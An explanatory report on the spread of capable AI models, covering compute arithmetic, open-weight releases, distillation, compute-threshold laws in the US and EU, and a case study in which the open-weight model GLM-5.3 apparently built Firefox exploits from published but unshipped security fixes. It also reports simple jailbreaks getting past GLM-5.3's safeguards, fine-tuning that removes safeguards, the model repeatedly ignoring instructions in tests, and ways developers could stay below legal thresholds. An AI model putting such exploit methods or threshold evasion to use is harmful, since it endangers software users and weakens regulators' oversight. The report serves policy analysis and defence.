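# Proliferation of AI Models: Why Controls on Computing Power and Model Distribution May Fail

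## How AI models spread, and what governments can control

AI proliferation is the spread of capable AI models beyond the organisations that first built them. The definition in the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* covers models that anyone may download, as well as leaked or stolen ones. The worry is that these models may have dangerous capabilities, which could cause large-scale harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make a biological weapon. If thousands of people hold copies of such a model, no company or government can switch it off. Governments and companies have mostly tried to control the computing power used to train models and who may obtain or use them afterwards.

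A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple arithmetic units. The strength of each connection between units is a number, called a weight (or parameter). During training, computers set the weights by running billions or trillions of examples through the network and repeatedly adjusting them to improve its guesses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

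Training produces a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model, which engineers call inference. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a much smaller set of examples, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can make a model better at reading X-ray images, but it can also remove safeguards such as the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

Developers differ in what they do with the file. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and sells access through its own service, so Claude is a closed model. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the weights of its R1 model online in January 2025 for anyone to download, which makes R1 an open-weight model. Some companies take a middle course and let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the file. People often call open-weight models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos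 and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that most of these releases leave out the training data or much of the code, so outsiders could not rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for controlling the spread of AI, since the weights alone are enough to run the model and change it.

### The arithmetic of training and running

The usual measure of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as a multiplication. A rule of thumb gives the total from two numbers:

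training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain where the six comes from. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter (roughly one multiplication and one addition). Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about four more. The computers repeat this for every token in the training data.

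So for a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The rule leaves out some work, such as the extra calculation that very long texts require, but it is still fairly accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the rule and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

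Training the example model takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip of the mid-2020s, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and real training runs reach between 20% and 60% of that speed. At 40%, one H100 would need about 700 years to train the model, and 10,000 of them would need 26 days. Clusters of that size exist. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, and Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 by July 2024.

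Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the requirement at 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time) and only a few to run it. The gap is this wide because generating a token requires only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter. The example model above could therefore generate 45 trillion tokens before using as much computing power as its training did. The weights of the top open-weight models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

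The spread of frontier AI models is hard to control mostly because building one is an industrial project, while storing a copy is about as hard as storing a film collection.

### How ability gets out

The simplest way to spread a model is to publish it. By July 2025, Hugging Face, the main website for open models, hosted more than 200,000 models that generate text, according to Özcan and colleagues. Most of these are far behind the frontier, and many are altered versions of other people's models.

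Weights can also spread against the developer's wishes. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of the first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, according to the Centre for Future Generations, users had posted the file on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. Theft would be worse, because the thief could take a frontier model that its developer had decided to keep closed, and would have no reputation or business to protect. As of December 2025 no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That is mildly reassuring at best, because a competent thief would keep the theft secret, and the same report warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers.

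Distillation can transfer some of a strong model's abilities to a weaker one without access to the strong model's file. Someone collects a large number of the strong model's answers, often through its ordinary public interface, and trains the weaker model on them. In an early example from March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 to make Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA on text from an OpenAI model. They later took Alpaca offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for making it stayed on the web.

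Finally, another developer can train its own model to the same level, and improving methods make this cheaper every year. Better security at the first developer doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't require copying anything.

Developers can combine these routes. Alpaca's developers started with Meta's weights and trained the model on outputs from OpenAI, without paying for either company's original training run.

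### The case for controlling compute

A government could try to control the inputs to training, which are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are hard to control because, like model weights, they are information, which costs almost nothing to copy. In the 1970s, for example, the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Compute is easier to control, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest early argument for starting with it. A cluster for training frontier models is hard to hide because it contains tens of thousands of chips, draws as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes, and sits in a building that can cover several football fields. Whoever holds the chips can deny others access, and two users can't use the same capacity at once.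 Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Very few firms design or make the chips. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

Researchers have found fairly regular "scaling laws", by which a model's basic performance improves as its training compute grows. Particular skills follow these laws less closely and can appear suddenly. Governments can therefore use compute to estimate roughly how capable a model will be before it exists. They can also use it to learn who is training what, to steer chips towards some users and away from others, and to enforce rules. Two kinds of law build on this reasoning. Thresholds attach duties to models above a set amount of training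 compute, and export controls require a licence before chips go to certain countries.

Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for regulating training, rather than only harmful uses as governments do with most products. First, running a single copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it, so little that an inspector would have great trouble finding it. Second, harm need not grow with the scale of use. A model has to design a new pathogen only once, and the design can then be sent by email.

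The paper describes several weaknesses in controls on computing power. Any fixed limit on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve, and a specialised model might be dangerous without needing much compute. Buyers also have reasons to smuggle hardware. Satellite images can show where a data centre is but not what its computers are working on, and closer monitoring puts privacy at risk and gives more power to whoever does it.

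A further limit, more important for proliferation, is that controls on compute are most effective before a model exists. Most AI computing goes into inference, because companies serve millions of people at once, and a regulator can see operations of that size. But a group running one copy for its own purposes needs perhaps a few dozen chips, by the paper's estimate, and Barnett's figure is lower still. Once a dangerous model is in circulation, a government would have to extend its monitoring from the large training clusters to every small cluster able to run the model, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

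### The case for controlling distribution

After releasing a finished model, a developer that keeps the weights private can still watch for misuse, ban users, fix a flaw for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) says "there are no take-backs" with published weights. A developer that publishes them permanently gives up all of these controls.

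Websites can delete a model, which deters casual users but works less well on determined ones. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) gives the example of GPT4chan, a model trained on racist hate speech. People had downloaded it nearly 1,500 times before it was removed, and any of them could have passed it on.

Safeguards also tend to fail once a model is published. Users can deliberately remove them by fine-tuning the model, and Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened them while adapting a model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests did not detect the change. Licences offer even less protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. The most promising technical remedy is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that there is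 less dangerous knowledge to unlock later. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this was ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

Keeping a model closed or deleting it does not guarantee that it won't spread. Training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves many intermediate versions, so a developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival government that every copy was gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

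A ban on publishing weights would have drawbacks, however. Few organisations can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and open weights let the rest build on work that others have paid for. Developers have adapted open models to minority languages that large companies neglect, and to tasks like legal drafting and medical note-taking. Users can run a model on their own machines without sending sensitive data to another company. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, which makes it more likely that someone will find its flaws. If only a handful of firms can offer capable AI, those firms hold a great deal of power over everyone else.

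These benefits are hard to value. Özcan and colleagues, who are sympathetic to openness, found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models and had to rely on related evidence. One estimate is that ordinary open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, and the software platform GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open projects in generative AI in 2024, almost double the year before. Those numbers show that developers like open tools, but not how much would be lost if they had to rent a closed model. Kembery also objects to the common claim that open weights "democratise" AI, because democracy is a way of making decisions together and a population could decide democratically to restrict a tool. People can also benefit from a drug that AI helped to discover without using the model themselves.

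The benefits of publishing a model probably outweigh the risks if the model is too weak to do serious damage. The dispute is about the most capable models, where much depends on how much danger a release adds to what is already available, which is difficult to estimate in advance. A series of releases can also raise the total risk a great deal even if each increase looks small.

### Big Compute and Proliferation

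Kembery describes two pictures of AI that underlie much of this debate. In the "Big Compute" picture, a model's ability comes from its scale. Capable models are therefore few and well known, their developers keep them closed, and they run in large data centres that governments can track. Regulators can watch a small number of companies and leave everyone else alone.

In the "Proliferation" picture, ability comes loose from scale. Five developments push in this direction, and their initials spell SHADOW:

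- Small models reach dangerous abilities with too little compute to trigger legal duties.
- Hidden models escape notice because they fall below a reporting limit, because their developers fail to report them, or because they come from another country.
- Augmented models gain abilities after training, through better prompting, added software or fine-tuning. One study that Kembery cites found improvements worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, at under 1% of the cost.
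- Decentralised processes spread the computing over many scattered machines, or over chips that anonymous owners rent out.
- Open-weight models let people skip the expensive part entirely.

A government in this second world does not know who has which model, and it has far more people to police, many of them abroad. Mistakes also tend to be permanent. The government has to worry about old models as well as new ones, because somebody may find a way to improve a model that looked harmless when it came out. Kembery suggests that the usual image of a frontier is misleading here and prefers a high-water mark, with every model below it still a concern.

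By 2024, the five developments were at very different stages. Decentralised computing was tiny. Akash, a marketplace for renting other people's chips, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. But open-weight models already matched closed models from a few months earlier on several tests. Kembery expected large data centres to keep mattering, and argued that if small models grew dangerous, oversight of compute would become more important but harder to carry out.

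Both pictures can be accurate at once, for different models. New abilities tend to appear first in a few very large clusters, where Big Compute describes the situation well. Some months later, similar abilities appear in models that anyone can download.

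## GLM-5.3 and the Firefox fixes: finding dangerous capabilities after release

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later. On 29 October, after the weights had been available for roughly two months, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could get past the defences of the web browser Firefox by studying security fixes that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. The attack worked on six releases in a row and cost about $1,000 each time.

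### The experiment

Firefox is open-source software, so anyone can read its code and every change to it. When Mozilla repairs a security flaw, the repair appears in the public code before the next version reaches users. Security engineers call the time in between the patch gap. Mozilla presents these repairs as ordinary improvements, but a skilled reader can sometimes work out the flaw from the repair and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. According to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), attacking during the patch gap used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to the strongest closed models, so few attackers could do it.

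*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a test meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The team gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever information was public on the day of release. After a single instruction to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, the model worked alone. It had to work out which code changes concerned security, choose the flaws and plan the attack. Its task was to build a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without a click from the visitor. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords, or the login cookies that let someone pose as the user on other sites.

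GLM-5.3 succeeded against every version that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12. None of the companies that ran the model for Epoch, including Z.ai itself, refused the work. Epoch had described the task as a security exercise, but a real attacker could describe it the same way.

The $1,000 covers only a successful attack after the preparation was done. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including on building a realistic offline environment and running preliminary tests. An attacker would also have to do some of that work, but only once.

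The six successes are also not fully independent. The attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw from the patch gap with the same unpublished flaw, which they needed to get past Firefox's other protections. Epoch reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and this should make similar attacks harder. Attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although Epoch spent about another $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

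Still, a freely available model had done a specialist's job by itself, against software with about 200 million users.

### Why the finding came late

GLM-5.3's ability to hack should not have surprised anyone, because Z.ai had trained it to do so. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported at the launch that the model had practised on cyber tasks during training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published the model's scores on two hacking tests and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined it. On 17 September the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

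But Mozilla cannot learn from a high score on a hacking test that its way of publishing repairs has become unsafe. Finding that out required a separate test, which Epoch devised, built and paid for. The weights were already public by the time Epoch had an answer.

The delay illustrates the argument that as developers release more models, the dangerous ones get harder to find in time. Nobody can reliably tell what a model can do by inspecting its file, so people have to test it. A failed test doesn't prove much. Epoch's failure with Chrome could mean that Chrome is safe from GLM-5.3, or that Epoch used the wrong instructions.

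Testing a model properly for dangerous capabilities takes people with rare skills. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. To measure knowledge of chemistry and biology, it built two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions and had people with doctorates or similar experience answer them for comparison. To check whether a model could write usable laboratory instructions, it scored the instructions against a list of essential components and then tried some in a real laboratory. Computers can mark some tests, but the tests closest to real harm tend to need experts. UK AISI acknowledges that it may still underestimate what models can do.

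Testing even one prominent model can take weeks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished assessing it 22 days later, on 8 July. By then, anyone who wanted the weights could have downloaded them.

Testers also have to decide which version of a model to test. Users fine-tune models and connect them to "scaffolds", added software that lets a model use tools or break a long job into parts. UK AISI measured the effect of scaffolds on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems. In late 2024, outsiders' best scaffolds raised the average success rate almost 40% above that of the best model with only a basic scaffold. That advantage has since shrunk, possibly because the test became too easy. A model's results on release day may therefore be a poor guide to what the versions in use six months later can do.

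### New abilities from old weights

Later inventions can also make an old model more capable. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In February 2025, researchers released s1, a collection of 1,000 problems with written-out reasoning, and showed that briefly fine-tuning an ordinary model on it could teach the model to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. They used a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but anyone who had kept a copy of Llama could apply the same data to it at very little cost. A tester in July 2024 could not have measured the result, because nobody had yet published a cheap way for outsiders to turn Llama into a reasoning model.

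This example is only mildly dangerous. Reasoning has many harmless uses, and DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 the month before, so an upgraded Llama would have added little to what people already had. The same upgrade would matter much more if the old model were the strongest available to the public.

GLM-5.3 is a more worrying case. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), by the Italian technology company noze, Z.ai built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and announced that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the first and largest stage. noze also reports that the new model is more than three times as good as the old one at exploiting flaws. CAISI completed a careful assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and five weeks later Z.ai announced a model from the same base that was far better at hacking. No test of GLM-5.2 as it stood in July would have revealed this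 improvement. Most people who had downloaded GLM-5.2 lacked the expert staff and the many chips that Z.ai used, but a well-funded group with the June weights had much the same starting point.

### How many models there will be

All of this would be manageable if there were only a few models to watch. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, thresholds that European and American rules have used to identify large models.

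Their starting point is the total amount of computing power that will go into AI. One estimate has this growing 3.4-fold a year, while records of past training runs suggest 6.3-fold. Kumar and Manning trust the first estimate more and give it three times the weight:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1-fold growth a year

They assume that 40% of total compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes into running models and into experiments. Each year's largest training run takes a share of the training compute, mostly between 5% and 50%. They divide the training compute between larger and smaller models as developers did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of training compute, and models in the next factor of ten took about 9%. They then fill each size band with randomly drawn models until the band's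 compute runs out, and count the models above each threshold. They repeat this 1,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs.

The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (103 to 306 in 90% of the runs) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148).

The method passes its own checks, but they are fairly easy. Its ranges contain the true counts for 2020 to 2023, years that were also used to build it. For the end of 2024, it estimated 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the actual 24, but it used the true size of that year's largest model as an input.

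Epoch AI's list of models, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, provides a better check. It has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is almost exactly on course between Kumar and Manning's medians of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. It has two models above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and, less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. That is slightly behind their forecast, which rises from zero to seven over 2025. The list is too old to test their medians for the end of 2026, which are 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 24 above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. That is close to 24, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both forecasts rely on the same Epoch database.

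Even counting the models is hard. Epoch found 22 more that it could not confidently place below 10²⁵ FLOP. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, and Epoch's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch also counts a base model and any models further trained from it as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would too, so the jump in hacking ability between them would not change the count.

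To illustrate what this growth would do to the people who test models, suppose that the world's public evaluators can together examine 15 models a year thoroughly, which is about UK AISI's pace over its first two years. (The real worldwide figure is surely different.) Suppose also that they try to test every new model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and that Kumar and Manning's median forecasts come true.

| Year | New models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models tested | Backlog at year's end |
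|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 15 | 7 |
| 2026 | 32 | 15 | 24 |
| 2027 | 40 | 15 | 49 |
| 2028 | 48 | 15 | 82 |

Doubling capacity to 30 tests a year would cut the final backlog to 30. If each model also led to one modified version that needed its own test, the backlog would be 164 even with the doubled capacity.

Sensible evaluators would skip most of the models above a fixed line that are well behind the best, and by 2028 there will be many of these. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many new models each year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median stays at 14 to 16 from 2025 to 2028, so fifteen tests a year would just about cover those models. The backlog is therefore a serious problem only if testing the strongest models is not enough.

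### Warning from the frontier

The Firefox case is good evidence that testing the strongest models does give warning of what open-weight models will later be able to do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic tried it on 18 recent Firefox security patches, and it built eight working exploits. This result was public by early June, nearly three months before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. Anyone who read it could have guessed that an open-weight model would eventually do something similar, and roughly when, since open-weight models tend to trail closed ones by some months. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

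Testers can also compare new models with older closed ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities resembled those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, so testers can apply much of what they learned from Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2.

So software makers and governments can use frontier tests to learn what to prepare for, but they still have to prepare fast enough. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but the six Firefox versions that GLM-5.3 broke came out at about that pace, and the model never needed more than two days to break one.

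A frontier test also doesn't show how easily people can misuse later models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. The team works for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in making a rival look reckless. But Epoch, which sells no competing model, met no refusals from GLM-5.3.

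The warning is least reliable for models that specialise. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, which measures how well models build exploits, GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4% against Mythos 5's 78.0%. A developer that focuses training on one skill can apparently catch up in that skill while trailing in others. Sastry and colleagues' worry about specialised models that need little compute also applies here. A small model trained only on some dangerous part of biology might be the first to have that capability, so no stronger general model would have revealed the danger beforehand.

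### More people looking

Defenders of open weights also reply that publishing a model lets far more people search it for problems. CAISI, Anthropic, Epoch and the security firm Irregular all examined GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, and that it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

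Closed models can be harder for outsiders to examine. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI could not finish its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. Refusals improve safety but make a model's capabilities harder to measure. The developer of a closed model can switch them off for chosen testers, but this lets the developer decide who can test the model fully.

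Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects when it launched GLM-5.3. Epoch's experiment also led to a fix in Firefox.

This reply is right that outsiders find things the developer missed or did not look for, but it is weaker on timing. Once outsiders have the weights, the developer can't take them back. Epoch didn't need the weights, because it paid hosting companies to run the model. Z.ai could have offered that kind of access to many more testers during the two weeks when it was still holding back the weights.

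Outsiders also choose what to examine, and they mostly focus on well-known models. Few people will spend $100,000 testing an obscure fine-tuned version with a few hundred downloads.

When a dangerous capability is discovered after release, the remaining option is to repair whatever the model can attack. Mozilla could do this quickly because browsers update themselves. Other targets take longer to repair. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told reporters that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week. If the capability involved a biological weapon, the equivalent of a patch might be a new vaccine.

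The one broad measure available does not yet show the feared wave of attacks. Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* on 7 October that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June. This is too early to count as evidence about GLM-5.3, whose weights had been out for little more than a month.

Ament and colleagues advise software makers to act as if the next model can already do this. They recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Secrecy offers limited protection, because models are also getting better at reading finished programs whose source code was never public. Anthropic gave 21 patches for the core of Windows, without the source code, to Claude Mythos Preview, which produced eight complete attacks that took an ordinary user's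 account to full control of the machine.

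## Legal thresholds on training compute in the United States and the European Union

No government can examine every new model closely, so lawmakers need an easy way to decide which ones to examine. Most have chosen a threshold on training compute.

### The laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. Companies that rent out computers also had to report very large clusters, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The order did not prohibit anyone from publishing weights. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

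California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, test their models, and be able to shut them down. The shutdown duty would have applied only to copies under the developer's control, but supporters of open weights still feared that developers would be liable for what other people did with altered copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

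The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. Developers who publish their weights under an open licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

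Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer that publishes weights must release the same report as one that sells access, because the law counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it.

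New York's RAISE Act was at first stricter than California's law. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in March 2026 removed that ban and a requirement for yearly independent audits, and copied California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley. New York kept its shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and large developers must register with a new state office.

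| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for biological models) | Report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Safety plans, testing, ability to shut down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce risk, report incidents | In force |
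| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information, report incidents | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus registration | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Neither state law lets officials block a release because the model is dangerous. Both require developers to disclose information, which may embarrass a careless company or warn a government, but a developer that files the right documents can still publish its weights. Regulators also have to trust the compute figures that developers report. Ansari found that neither the United States nor the EU had an independent technical way to check how much compute a company had used.

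### How a fixed number loses its grip

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well below the European threshold. The model scored about 66 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests, according to the data in Scher (2025), *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released 14 months earlier, scored below 30 but exceeds the threshold because it took about ten times as much compute.

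Some of that difference comes from algorithmic progress, which lets developers get more ability from each operation, and some comes from post-training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to train it to reason. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, cites an estimate that early reasoning training improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. On those tests, the model would perform like one trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the total counted under California's law would be 5.2 × 10²⁵, about half the law's threshold.

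California and New York count fine-tuning and other later training towards the total, so a developer that uses enough compute in post-training can push an older model over the threshold. But California's definition covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute. Somebody who downloads a published frontier model and spends a few hundred dollars removing its safeguards uses almost no compute, and so has no duties under SB 53, although the altered model may be more dangerous than the original.

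Distillation creates a similar gap, because the new model's total excludes the compute used to train the original model. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original model's abilities using 3% of the training compute. New York's original bill, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, also counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had made it by distilling one, but the March amendments deleted that clause.

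Finally, a model can do better if it spends longer on each answer, either reasoning at greater length or making many attempts and choosing the best. None of the laws counts this extra computing. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in a model that gets enough time to think. The user then pays for the extra computing with every answer. That would be too expensive for a product with millions of customers, but it's a small obstacle to somebody who needs one working attack. Barnett notes that if a dangerous level of ability requires a very large amount of inference, it may only be possible on big clusters, which governments can monitor.

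A developer could also deliberately combine these methods to stay below a threshold. Few companies have much reason to do so now because the duties are light, but stricter duties would give more companies a reason.

### How fast the requirements fall

How long a threshold stays useful depends mainly on how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes

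years = log 10 ÷ log r

Published estimates of r, the factor by which the compute needed to match a given model falls each year, range from 3 to 60. If a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, enough to reach California's threshold, developers could match it with 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, in about 2.1 years at r = 3, one year at r = 10, or about seven months at r = 60.

The differences get much larger after that. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10,000 H100 chips about nine and a half months at 40% of their top speed. After three years of progress at 3× a year, the same result would take about 3,500 chips for a month. At 10× it would take about 100 chips for a month, which many universities could manage. At 60×, a single chip could do it in two weeks. That last figure is hard to believe, which is a good reason to doubt that anything like 60× a year could continue for three years.

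Ho collected the main estimates in February 2026. The most cited comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which he led. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker produced another in 2025, and Ho and other colleagues published a third that year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
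| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6×, 10× or 20×, depending on the method | 2× to 400× | Mostly pre-training |
| Scher, 2025 | 16× or 57×, depending on the average | 2× to 200× for his overall guess of 20× | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 |
| Ho, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× | Personal best guess for all training |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher estimates catch-up, which is how much less compute later developers need to reach a level of ability that some model has already reached. Other researchers estimate how much improved methods help the leaders reach new levels. Catching up is usually easier, because the followers know that the goal is possible, may have read how it was done, and can train on the leader's outputs. The 2024 study also left out post-training, and its data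 ended before reasoning models appeared.

The data are also thin. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and tests go out of date within a few years. For each level of ability, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to estimate how fast the compute requirement was falling. Most levels had fewer than ten such models, and some had only two or three. The line implied a 30,000-fold improvement per year at one level and barely twofold at another. Scher's 16× is the median of these results. The 57×, usually rounded to 60×, is a weighted average of the same results on a logarithmic scale, and the 30,000-fold outlier raises it.

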